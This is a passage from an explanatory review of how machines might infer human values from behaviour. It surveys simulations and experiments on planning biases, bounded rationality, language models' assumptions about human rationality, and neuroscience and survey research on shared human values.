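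They simulated such errors in four gridworlds by giving the person one random set of possible routes and letting the robot assume another. They sorted the errors into five classes of 24 cases each. The median regret, measured against a robot that knew the person's real options, was zero in every class, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did. They also proved that the average regret is zero if the person would choose the same route from either set and if the real and assumed sets are equally likely to be swapped. The regret from cases in which the robot wrongly adds options then cancels out the regret from cases in which it wrongly omits them.

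In the worst class, the best route was one that only the robot thought was available, and the person also had options that the robot had overlooked. Regret in this class could be ten times the highest regret in the classes with only one of these errors. At the extreme, the robot took the person's choice to be the worst possible one for her true reward, and so inferred the opposite of what she wanted.

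Mistakes about which options real people consider are unlikely to cancel out as neatly, because people overlook options in systematic ways. To illustrate this, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who assumes that every route must end at the square marked "goal". She therefore never considers a route that avoids the lava but ends elsewhere, and demonstrates a long route to the goal that crosses some lava. The robot assumes that she considered the lava-free route and rejected it. Its regret was 0.666, in a world where the goal is worth 2.

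A machine could easily make the same mistake about the snoozer. If she has never thought of putting the alarm across the room, keeping it by the bed isn't evidence of whether she wants to get up. But a machine built to assume she considered both positions would treat that placement as evidence that she wants to sleep. The fourth of the seven candidate assumptions, knowing what people believe, therefore has to include knowing which options they have thought of.

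### Assumptions that are true by design

Simulation can show whether an assumption, if true, is strong enough to recover people's rewards. In Shah and colleagues' test, assuming that people plan alike in similar tasks was not enough until they also started from a near-optimal model of the planner or used known rewards. The near-perfect scores in *Supervised Reward Inference* show that labelled behaviour from a fixed source is enough.

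Tests on simulated people can't establish whether the assumption is true of real people, because the programmers make it true in the simulation. Each of Shah and colleagues' demonstrators keeps the same bias in all 8,000 tasks because its code does not change. Each also has a reward function that is separate from its planner, which nobody has shown to be true of humans. The simulated biases are ones psychologists have already described, so an algorithm may do well on all of them and fail on one that nobody has thought of.

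Researchers could make these tests harder by breaking the assumptions, for example by training an algorithm on a myopic program and then testing it on an overconfident one. The gridworld benchmark keeps the demonstrator the same throughout. *Human irrationality* comes closest to such a test because it has the observer assume the wrong kind of bias, in which case inference could do worse than no inference at all. Only studies of real people can measure how often they change their way of planning between tasks that look alike to an observer.

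## Experiments on how people plan and how they read each other

Simulations can show what could be inferred about people's values if an assumption about planning were true, but testing whether it is true requires experiments with people. Experiments can also test the argument from agreement, which holds that people reach similar views about what someone wants because they share assumptions they did not learn from watching others. These questions are separate because observers could all share the same wrong theory of how people plan.

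### Temptation and false beliefs

Psychologists often describe impatience with a hyperbolic curve, which multiplies the value of a reward $d$ days away by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ is larger for more impatient people. The curve can explain why people who prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days switch to the 100 dollars on the thirtieth day. If $k$ is 1, the larger payment is worth about 3.44 dollars at first and the smaller one about 3.23, but on the thirtieth day the larger is worth 55 dollars and the smaller 100.

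The same curve can describe a snoozer who wants to be up but gives in. Suppose that two more hours in bed are worth 3 to her, that an early start is worth 5 but the benefit comes two hours later, and that $k$ is 2 per hour. At six in the morning, bed is worth 3 and the early start is worth $5/(1+4) = 1$. At ten the night before, they are worth $3/17 \approx 0.18$ and $5/21 \approx 0.24$. She therefore prefers the early start when she sets the alarm at ten, but prefers to stay in bed when it rings at six.

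Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an algorithm that infers rewards while allowing for this kind of impatience and for false beliefs. In their model, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, as seen from $d$ steps earlier, is

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

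Here $U$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the person expects to take there. She chooses by applying the Boltzmann formula to these values. As in the gridworld tests, she can be naive or sophisticated about temptation. If she is naive, she predicts $a'$ as if she will still see the options from a distance when she reaches them, while if she is sophisticated, she predicts it with the delay set to zero. If she may have false beliefs, the model also averages over the states she thinks she might be in.

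The algorithm starts with a wide range of possible people, who differ in their rewards, beliefs, impatience and noise, and in whether they are naive, sophisticated or not impatient at all. It then uses Bayes' rule to reweight each candidate in proportion to how well that candidate predicts the observed behaviour.

In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. If she had only wanted doughnuts, she would have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop. According to the algorithm, she either chooses very erratically or is a naive planner. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. She may be avoiding temptation, but if a noodle shop on her route is closed, she may instead have wanted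 noodles and not known it was closed.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's own. They first showed 120 people Alice's or Beth's trip, after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. The participants rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. In another experiment, 71 people saw one of the trips without this background and explained it in their own words. False beliefs and ordinary preferences scored higher than temptation, both in people's explanations and in the algorithm's calculations. Temptation can explain these trips only if the rewards fall within a narrow range, so it starts out less probable.

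In the last experiment, participants saw somebody who chose doughnuts on two trips and the cafe on one. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the cafe, whereas a version without impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the cafe trip as noise. Of the 50 participants, 54% said that the person preferred the cafe. The similarity of the two percentages is only weak evidence that people reason like the algorithm. Evans and colleagues give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, and the usual formula for 50 independent answers gives about 14, so either margin includes an even split. Also, the 59% is the algorithm's confidence in one answer, while the 54% is the share of participants who gave that answer. If all the participants had reasoned exactly like the algorithm and reported their best guess, all of them would have chosen the cafe. The result is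 evidence against the idea that everyone simply counts visits, but random guessing would have produced much the same split.

These experiments show that people find temptation and ignorance natural explanations of behaviour. They cannot test whether those explanations are correct, because Alice and Beth are fictional and have no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard because they assumed that people are good at inferring preferences in simple, familiar settings. They called finding another standard a priority for later work.

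### Planning as well as the cost of thinking allows

An observer who allows for impatience and false beliefs still misses many other kinds of human error, and a list of biases doesn't show which ones will matter in a new task. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* gives this as one reason engineers still assume near-optimal choice. The assumption is false, but the paper points out that it supports algorithms that scale and make predictions about new situations.

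Resource rationality is a candidate for a general assumption that is less false. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* describes the method as deriving people's thinking strategies from the assumption that they make rational use of limited mental resources. A resource-rational person would choose the way of thinking $h$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{reward from the plan that } h \text{ produces}\big] - c\,N(h)$$

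where $N(h)$ is the number of mental steps and $c$ is the cost of each one. Perfect planning is the special case in which thinking is free. When thinking is costly, the person may stop at a good enough plan or ignore distant consequences, and the formula predicts when she will do so.

Testing this prediction requires a way to observe people's thinking. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* notes that many planning strategies lead to the same decision and that people's reports of their own thinking can be incomplete or inaccurate. Psychologists therefore hide the relevant information on a screen and record what people click to reveal it.

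In one game of this kind, players steered a cartoon spider along a three-step route through a web. Each stop held a hidden gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Players could reveal the points at a stop by clicking on it, but then had to wait three seconds before clicking again. The game had only eight possible routes but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks. An observer who saw only the chosen route would learn very little about how the player chose it.

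The players planned well for the effort they made. On average, they earned 0.92 points less than the best possible strategy with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. They also changed their strategy to suit the game, looking first at the ends of the routes when the largest gains and losses were there, and comparing the first steps when the largest ones were at the beginning. In seven of the eight versions of the task, the resource-rational model predicted behaviour better than flexible combinations of known rules of thumb.

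Players also made a consistent error. They tended to check the stops in the order in which they would visit them, even where this had no advantage. In one version, 92% of their clicks followed this order, compared with 76% for the ideal strategy. The researchers had to add this habit to the model to predict people well. The conditions also favoured good planning, because players practised with immediate feedback and the screen kept the revealed numbers in view, while someone snoozing an alarm at six has neither advantage.

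People also differ in how far ahead they plan. *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* compares younger and older adults in a game that rewards looking ahead. The older adults planned fewer steps ahead and chose more noisily, even after the researchers accounted for their slower processing and weaker spatial memory. Most participants planned at least two steps ahead in a three-step task but fewer than two in an easier two-step task, which suggests that they adjusted their effort to the difficulty. An observer therefore can't measure a person's planning depth in one task and assume it holds in others. An observer who assumed that an older person plans as far ahead as a young adult might also mistake a failure to look ahead for a lack of interest in later outcomes.

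These results support a shared form for the planner more than shared parameter values. Some researchers doubt that even the form is shared. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes a rival tradition, ecological rationality, which emphasises fast, simple rules suited to particular surroundings. Such rules can produce the same behaviour as carefully weighing pros and cons in a familiar task, but may produce different behaviour in an unfamiliar one, where an observer most needs the assumption of a shared form to hold.

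### Simplified pictures of a task

People can save effort by thinking less about a plan or by planning with a simpler picture of the situation. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the second with the example of someone who pulls a coffee table across a living room. She has considered how the table will move but not the couch behind her, so she walks into the couch.

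They propose that people choose which causes and effects to consider by weighing usefulness against complexity. The value of a simplified picture $c$, which they call a construal, is

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best plan according to the simplified picture, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real situation, and $|c|$ is the number of effects in the picture. In a maze where each step lowers $U$ by 1, considering an obstacle is worthwhile if it saves more than one step.

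This rule limits how much a person can lose by simplifying. If the full picture contains $N$ effects, the chosen picture must be worth at least as much as the full one, and so

$$U(\pi_{\text{full}}) - U(\pi_c) \le N - |c|$$

Someone who ignores five obstacles loses at most five steps. People who simplify in this way ignore details that make little difference, so an observer could safely attribute small oversights to simplification, but not large ones.

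In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues had 161 people navigate twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then report how aware they had been of each obstacle. The theory predicted these reports. The researchers then designed mazes in which an important obstacle was far from the best route, so that people could not notice it just by passing it. Afterwards, participants saw two possible obstacles and chose which one had been in the maze. The theory predicted their accuracy and confidence.

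Two control groups helped rule out other explanations. One group looked at the same patterns for the same length of time but did an unrelated task. The other followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning them. The theory still helped predict the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for both groups. In another version, participants had to hover over hidden obstacles to reveal them, and the theory predicted which ones they inspected and for how long. The theory ranked first or second among eleven single predictors on all nine measures. Its rivals were based on distance, search methods and similar factors.

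Ho and colleagues calculated the best simplification by trying every subset of the obstacles, which no person could do. They leave open how people find a good simplification without first considering everything. They also gave participants the goal, so their tests provide evidence about planning but not about what people want.

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a method for inferring rewards. In their example, a woman wants coffee from a bakery inside a courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. If she assumes all the buildings are locked, she goes to a fast-food place outside. An observer who knows about the unlocked door would wrongly conclude that she prefers fast food.

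Their algorithm infers the reward function $R$ and the person's picture of the world $\tilde T$ together:

$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid R, \tilde T)\, P(R, \tilde T)$$

One test of the joint method used simulated people who walked through mazes to a pink or a yellow goal. Some blocks had gaps that people could walk through, but some of the simulated people treated every block as solid. In the hardest of four scenarios, the simulated person preferred pink and did not notice the gaps. She went to pink on the one map where she could reach it without using a gap, and to yellow on the other two. Standard IRL relied on the two visits to yellow and confidently inferred the wrong preference. The joint method correctly inferred that she preferred pink, because a person who preferred pink and overlooked the gaps would make exactly these three trips.

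Rane and colleagues then asked 100 people to make the same inferences. Between 98% and 99% identified the preferred goal in each of the three easier scenarios, and 70% did so in the hard one. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with standard IRL's. These correlations are based on only four scenarios, and the difference between them comes mainly from the hard one.

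Rane and colleagues also told participants that each person would always pick their preferred goal if they thought it was accessible, and that the gaps were easy to miss. These instructions gave participants a theory of planning, so they had to decide only whether the person had noticed the gaps. The experiment shows that people can reason with such a theory, but not that they would have come up with it themselves.

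Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the harm from ignoring a person's beliefs about the world, but it is too loose to be useful for a locked door. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and a complete error about whether one move is possible, the limit is 180, even though any two policies can differ in value by at most 20. The evidence that such errors are serious therefore comes from the simulated example.

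The mistake in that example is also larger than Ho and colleagues' rule would normally allow. Someone who simplified optimally would consider the gaps if reaching the bakery mattered enough to her. A theory that covers both kinds of case must add habits or biases to the trade-off between usefulness and complexity.

### Choosing the costs

Unless something limits how much effort we can assume each thought takes, resource rationality fits any behaviour and explains every mistake equally well. For any reward function and any action, we can suppose that the thoughts leading to every other action took too much effort. This reproduces Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any reward can be combined with some planner to produce any behaviour.

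What an observer infers about the snoozer's wants depends on how much effort he assumes it takes her to think. Suppose an early start is worth 5 to her and staying in bed is worth 3, but she won't get up without first thinking about the day ahead. If thinking takes 1 unit of effort, getting up is still worth it, so an observer who assumes this and sees her snooze should conclude that she wants the sleep. If it takes 3 units, she will snooze even though she would prefer to be up.

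Researchers can reduce this freedom by fixing the cost of thinking in advance or by measuring the thinking. Ho and colleagues did both. They assigned every obstacle the same cost, registered their predictions before collecting the data, and checked which obstacles people inspected. Their success is therefore more impressive than a good fit after the fact. But the theory doesn't explain why considering one obstacle should cost as much as taking one step, and they mention that other researchers could use richer costs or hard limits. Their predictions also improved when they allowed for further biases, such as a tendency to follow the edge of the maze.

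*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* adds a separate bias for each kind of object. A person who learned to drive in North Dakota might watch for ice by default, while someone from southern California might ignore it. The paper tested whether an observer could recover such biases from 125 drives by each of 1,000 simulated drivers. The estimates were better for a bias about traffic cones than for one about parked cars. The simulation penalised hitting a parked car so heavily that drivers attended to parked cars despite the bias, so the bias had little effect on their behaviour. An observer might therefore know least about the biases that could have the most serious effects in a new situation.

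Even if we measure the effort of planning correctly, a question about values remains. A resource-rational person always strikes the best balance between reward and effort, so by that standard she makes no mistakes. If the snoozer stays in bed because planning the day is too tiring, she may want a machine to do the planning for her and then get her up, or she may want to be left in bed. Her behaviour doesn't show whether the machine should maximize her reward alone or her reward minus the effort, because it is the same in both cases.

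### One model for many tasks

With resource rationality, researchers derive a separate model for each task from one principle. Binz, Akata and colleagues sought generality differently with Centaur, a program built like a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. They presented it in *Nature* in 2025 as a foundation model of human cognition. According to *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), Centaur receives an experiment's instructions in ordinary words and produces a response. It then receives the instructions again with that response added, and so on until the end.

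Critics accept that Centaur predicts behaviour in some tasks but dispute what this means. One of their test cases is the two-step task, in which a participant's first choice affects the options for the second. A "model-based" participant works out where each first choice is likely to lead, while a "model-free" one repeats whatever was rewarded before, which is a worse strategy in this task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur reproduces people's mixture of the two strategies, although it has no explicit mechanism for working out where a first choice will lead.

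The same paper reports an average log loss of 0.51 for Centaur on this task, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 60% for the choices people made. Random guessing would give 50% if every choice has two options. People's choices may be partly random, so the score does not show how much better a prediction could be.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to being a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. It adds that the same approach would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, including data that do not come from people. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* also rejects the claim that such models are general across domains.

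A missing mechanism is a serious fault in a theory of the mind, but an engineer who only needs predictions might tolerate it. For IRL, the problem with Centaur is the one Christiano raised, that accurate predictions do not distinguish good decisions from mistakes. Researchers can call model-free choices in the two-step task mistakes because they know that participants are trying to earn rewards. They do not know the goals of the person in Evans and colleagues' example, who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

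Such a program could still help indirectly. Researchers could change the goal in the instructions and record how the predicted behaviour changes. This would give them a planner, which is a map from goals to behaviour, and an observer could invert it to infer goals from behaviour. For this to work, the predictions would have to stay accurate for goals that the program had not seen. People would also have to pursue their own goals, such as the snoozer's goals for her morning, the way they pursue goals that an experimenter gives them in written instructions.

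### Reasoning back from choices

In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people infer each other's goals by inverse planning. On this account, an observer has a mental model of how a rational person would pursue each possible goal, and uses Bayes' rule to work out the goal from the person's actions. If that is right, people already use a form of IRL, and the assumptions they make might be a good place to look for a shared set.

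*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes a later test of this idea by Jern and colleagues (2017). Participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between groups of items, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person preferred item X. The items were sweets in one version and electric shocks in another.

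Suppose that every item has one of two equally likely values, one unit apart, and that the person is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 3$. The table gives the probability that a rational observer should assign to X having the higher of its two values.

| What the person chose | If the items are sweets | If the items are shocks |
|---|---|---|
| X, with no alternative | 50% | 50% |
| X instead of A | 73% | 73% |
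| X instead of A and B together | 77% | 63% |

Giving up two sweets for X is stronger evidence that a person likes X than giving up one. When the items are shocks, choosing X over two others is weaker evidence than choosing it over one, because almost anybody would take one shock to avoid two. An observer who only counted the rejected items would miss this difference.

People's rankings of the choices involving sweets had a correlation of 0.98 with those of two rational models. One model estimated how much the person valued X, and the other estimated how likely X was to be their favourite. For shocks, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.93. Simpler models, including ones based on features of the choices, did worse. In this task, people used something very close to the Boltzmann assumption. But the choices involved no waiting, hidden information or opportunity for a plan to go wrong, so people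 had little opportunity to use other assumptions.

### More rational than people are

Liu and colleagues compare these judgements with real choices between gambles. A typical question might offer 5 dollars for certain or a 50% chance of 10 dollars. Across 9,831 such problems, the share of people who chose an option correlated at only 0.48 with the predictions of a rule that always picks the higher average payoff. Liu and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how rational others are.

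The comparison supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it. The 0.98 comes from judgements about sweets and the 0.48 from choices between gambles, so the figures describe different behaviour. Liu and colleagues also use a narrow standard of rationality, the average payoff. Someone who takes 5 dollars for certain over a 50% chance of 12 may be bad at arithmetic, or may dislike uncertainty, in which case the choice reflects what she wants. The average-payoff standard counts her choice as a mistake either way, while IRL has to leave open whether it is a mistake or a preference.

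They also tested language models available in the spring of 2024. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the average-payoff rule and at 0.61 with people's actual choices. GPT-4 Turbo predicted people best, at 0.64. Without step-by-step reasoning, both models' predictions were much less rational but did not match people's choices any better. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

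The results were very different when the language models had to infer preferences from choices. GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation with people's rankings of 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. For shocks, this was higher than its correlation with either rational model. Of the language models, GPT-4o made the predictions about gambles closest to the average-payoff rule, and it also best matched how people interpret each other.

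These are old models, and newer ones may differ. In January 2026, economists published the results of giving classic experiments on human bias to several families of language models. Larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, while their answers to questions about beliefs were often rational. The experiments measured the models' own answers, and a model could imitate human biases without expecting them in others.

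The finding matters for methods that learn from labelled rewards, because systematic mistakes in the labels are hard to notice. If engineers used a language model to label human choices and checked the labels against human judges, agreement of 0.97 would make the labels look highly accurate even if the model and the judges both overestimated human rationality.

Liu and colleagues suggest training one model to match what people expect of each other and another to match what people do. Inferring rewards requires a planner of the second kind, but even an accurate one would not be enough to determine which departures from the average payoff are mistakes.

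### What agreement between observers shows

Armstrong and Mindermann's puzzle was that people agree about what others want even though behaviour does not determine it. The experiments suggest that people do agree, but much less in some cases than in others. In each of the easier scenarios in Rane and colleagues' study, two randomly chosen participants would agree about the preferred goal at least 96% of the time. In the hard scenario, where 70% gave one answer and 30% the other, they would agree only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). For the person who chose doughnuts twice and the cafe once, agreement would be about 50%, the same as for coin tosses.

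Agreement among observers was therefore high when the person's most frequent choice was also the right answer, but low when observers had to allow for temptation or for something the person had overlooked. Some of the disagreement may come from participants who were confused or not paying attention. Even so, the pattern is discouraging for anyone hoping to extract a common theory of human error from human observers, because they disagree in the cases that need such a theory.

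Where observers do agree, they probably share a prior, which could be wrong. If ten friends assume that people usually do what they want, all ten will conclude that the snoozer wants to sleep. Asking ten more friends who share that assumption would add no evidence. Their agreement would be informative only if they had independent evidence of what she wants, for instance if she had complained to several of them about missing her mornings.

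The prior may also vary between societies, as the 1984 comparison of Americans and Indians suggests. Suppose observers in one country tend to explain the sleeper's lie-in by her character, and observers in another by her circumstances. A machine trained on either group's judgements would agree closely with that group, but the first machine might infer that she likes sleeping late and the second that something had kept her awake.

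## Brain research and surveys on values that people share

Most of the assumptions tested so far concern how people plan. The fifth of the seven candidates concerns what people want. Under it, an observer assumes that people share some basic values before seeing any of their behaviour. No theorem can supply those values, so researchers have looked for them in the brains of mammals and in surveys of many societies.

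### Mammalian values as a starting point

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) suggest that human values consist of mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. A machine would start with the mammalian part and learn the rest by watching people. Every IRL system has to start from some rough idea of the values it is trying to learn, and Sarma and Hay argue that a more accurate idea would let it learn from fewer examples. This matters most for a machine that acts while it learns, because its wrong guesses can do harm.

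For the mammalian part, Sarma and Hay rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who described seven emotional systems in brain regions below the cortex. The table lists some of the behaviour they associate with each system.

| System | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Seeking | Exploring, and searching for things such as food or shelter |
| Rage | Attacking a specific threat |
| Fear | Freezing, and later fleeing |
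| Lust | Courtship and reproduction |
| Care | Looking after offspring and other loved ones |
| Panic or grief | Distress at separation, which drives animals to seek company |
| Play | Light-hearted mock fights, in which animals often take turns at being dominant |

Their example of a poor starting point is a household cooking robot that might correctly infer that the family cat is nutritious without recognising that the family loves it. A robot that expected people to care for others would at least have a reason to consider this before deciding what to cook.

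Sarma and Hay don't write their proposal as a formula, but one simple version would treat the reward function as a weighted sum:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i\, f_i(s,a)$$

Here $f_i(s,a)$ measures how well action $a$ in state $s$ satisfies system $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is how much that system matters to the person. The observer starts with a probability for every set of weights and updates it with Bayes' rule as they see more of the person's behaviour.

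A prior of this form could exclude some of the empty explanations that a preference for simplicity allows. If the weight on care must be positive, we cannot explain a mother feeding her child by saying that she wants the child to starve but is very bad at achieving this. The reward also cannot be zero everywhere.

But the prior restricts only the reward, so Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner still fits the behaviour under every set of weights. The assumption of shared values must therefore be combined with another, such as that people do better than chance.

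Sarma and Hay also leave most of the formula unspecified, proposing no way to calculate $f_i$ and no values for the weights. They acknowledge that they have omitted the details of IRL and the controversies in neuroscience.

### From emotions to rewards

The formula is hard to fill in because a list of emotions does not specify their objects. Panksepp (2007), in *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects*, describes the systems as "largely objectless" at first. A young rat fears the smell of cats, pain and sudden sounds, but it comes to fear the sight of a cat only after being threatened. Experience would also determine most of what people fear, seek or care for, which Panksepp thought left plenty of room for culture. Much of the observer's original problem therefore remains. The robot could assume that the family cares for somebody, but it would still have to infer from their behaviour that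 this includes the cat. Sarma and Hay admit that on a farm the same animal may be both companion and food.

The seven systems also omit some common wants. Panksepp separates emotions from bodily drives such as hunger and thirst, and from sensory pleasures such as taste. Sleep isn't on the list either, so an observer who used only the seven systems could not conclude that the snoozer stays in bed because she is tired, and might decide instead that she is afraid of the day ahead.

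One remedy is to lengthen the list of shared rewards. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) suggest that the rewards mammals share may include curiosity and learning skills. They add a separate group of rewards with human elaborations, such as belonging to a group, telling stories and giving gifts. A longer list is more likely to cover what a given person wants, but it also lets more reward functions fit the same behaviour.

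Even a complete list of emotions would not specify what people want. Suppose a woman turns down a free flight to visit her sister because she is afraid of flying. Her fear belongs in the reward function if she prefers to stay on the ground, but in the planner if she badly wants to go and can't make herself board. Her fear system could be equally active in both cases, so a machine couldn't determine from measuring it whether to book her a train or help her onto the plane.

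The seeking system raises a similar problem. Sarma and Hay link it to a dopamine pathway between two deep brain regions, the ventral tegmental area and the nucleus accumbens. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, doubts that this pathway counts as an emotion. He suggests it may be better to call it a broad motivational system, because it supports very diverse behaviour and helps animals remember how best to get food. A mechanism for learning how to get things sounds at least partly like a planner, so a list of values taken from the brain could include some of the mechanisms people use to pursue their values.

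### The dispute over emotional circuits

Researchers also disagree about whether the brain has seven such systems. In a 2006 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argued that anger, sadness and fear are not natural kinds, which are categories whose boundaries exist whether or not anyone perceives them. As Panksepp describes her view, the basic feelings are just positive and negative, and people build the familiar emotions from these through thought and social life.

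Panksepp replied that Barrett had relied on the wrong evidence. By his count, only about 2% of her research references concerned animal work on emotion. Electrical or chemical stimulation of certain regions deep in an animal's brain can produce emotional behaviour, and the animal later returns to or avoids the place where this happened. People who receive such stimulation typically report strong feelings. He considered stimulation studies better evidence than brain scans, which show only what brain activity accompanies an emotion.

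Panksepp also argued that scans might miss these systems because people have to lie still in a scanner, so they can't sob, play or lash out. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the most common method, suits quick mental events better than slow, strong feelings, and these circuits fire slowly and overlap. He preferred positron-emission tomography (PET), which covers minutes instead of seconds and lets researchers induce the feeling before the scan begins. He reported that most PET studies of strong emotion had found distinct effects in the deep regions that control emotion in animals.

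Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues, in *Of Mice and Men*, went through his seven systems and found a problem with each:

- For play, nobody had worked out a proper circuit, and the behaviours grouped under rage were too diverse to form one category.
- Panic, seeking and fear did correspond to identifiable circuits, but it was unclear whether the resulting behaviour was emotional.
- Care and lust also had specific circuits, but it was unclear whether these produced distinct feelings.

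They also disputed the evidence from stimulation. The neuroscientist Elliot Valenstein had concluded in 1973 that electrodes in apparently the same place often produce different behaviour in different animals, and that electrodes in very different places can produce the same behaviour in one animal. Often nothing specific happens. In a 1968 study, stimulation changed patients' moods, but not reliably, and sometimes made them laugh without feeling pleasure.

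Panksepp's point about scanners is a fair reason not to conclude that a system is absent just because a scan doesn't detect it. But it can't explain why stimulation, the evidence he prefers, gives such variable results. Later imaging work has not found a separate region for each emotion either. The review *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* describes a meta-analysis in which every area that responded to one basic emotion also responded to at least one other. This is stronger evidence against separate regions than against separate circuits, since Panksepp expected his circuits to overlap.

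More recent evidence supports some of the systems better than others. Adolphs describes circuits for defence and aggression that vertebrates share, centred on the periaqueductal grey, a structure deep in the brain that coordinates freezing, fleeing, breathing and heart rate. He considers defence and aggression the clearest emotions across species. Mating, parenting and play arguably belong with them, but vary so much between species that broad comparisons are less useful. This is a difficulty for the mammalian prior, because much of what a machine would need to know is how people treat their families and friends.

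How researchers analyse their data also affects whether they find distinct emotions. In *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a study that had matched brain patterns to 34 categories of emotion. They used a method that assumed little about how the data would vary, and found large differences between individuals but not the original matches. Barrett was one of the researchers and her theory predicts this result, so an independent check would be valuable. Still, an IRL system that took its prior from either analysis would also take on that analysis's assumptions.

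van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, who belong to neither camp, think that the two sides are partly studying different things. They define an emotion as the body's response to an outside event, and a feeling as the mind's representation of the resulting bodily changes. Supporters of basic emotions mostly study the former and Barrett's side mostly studies the latter. They describe the evidence on both sides as still limited, especially about how emotions and feelings evolved.

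One of their examples shows that facial expressions can be unreliable reward labels. Many primates, including humans, draw back their lips in a kind of smile to appease others in aggressive situations. A machine that treated every smile as a sign of satisfaction would wrongly infer that people enjoy being threatened.

The assumption of shared values could hold even if Panksepp is wrong, since people might all want safety and company without having a brain circuit dedicated to either. But if only positive and negative feelings are innate, biology supports a much weaker prior, roughly that people prefer feeling good to feeling bad.

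Rolls (2025) takes a third position in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, rejecting the idea of a few basic emotions and classifying emotions by the specific rewards and punishments involved and by the actions available. This is closer to the language of IRL, but it would make the list of emotions longer, so a machine would have no short list to start from.

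### Replicating the underlying science

Sarma and Hay soon raised doubts about the foundations of their own proposal. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) note that large replication projects had found very low success rates in several sciences, and they cite Barrett's suggestion that the literature on emotion may rest on questionable interpretations and unreliable methods. They propose that researchers identify "linchpin" results, whose confirmation would raise confidence in a whole body of work, and replicate those first, and they suggest theories of emotion as one of the places to start.

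A year later, Sarma and colleagues called reproducibility a key obstacle and had begun to collect suggestions for studies worth repeating. Replication would help with particular findings, such as whether stimulating a given site produces fear. It would help less with the argument between Panksepp and Barrett, who often agree about what happened in an experiment but disagree about whether to call it an emotion. Sarma and colleagues recognise this, and recommend workshops and structured expert discussion for such controversies.

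### What surveys find

Surveys ask people what they value, or record what their societies praise, without identifying the brain circuits involved. In 1992, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published a theory of ten basic values that he had tested in 20 countries: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Participants rated how important various items were as guiding principles in their lives. The theory arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Achievement, for example, is opposite benevolence, which here means concern for people close to oneself.

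In 2001, Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared average rankings of values from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 countries, schoolteachers in 56 and college students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. The averages were notably similar across countries, but in 2011 Ronald Fischer and Schwartz analysed surveys covering up to 67 countries and found that values varied much more among people within a country than between countries. The average ranking is therefore a weak guide to any one person's values.

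Anthropologists' records cover societies that such surveys rarely reach. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperation: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting others' property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a show of dominance.

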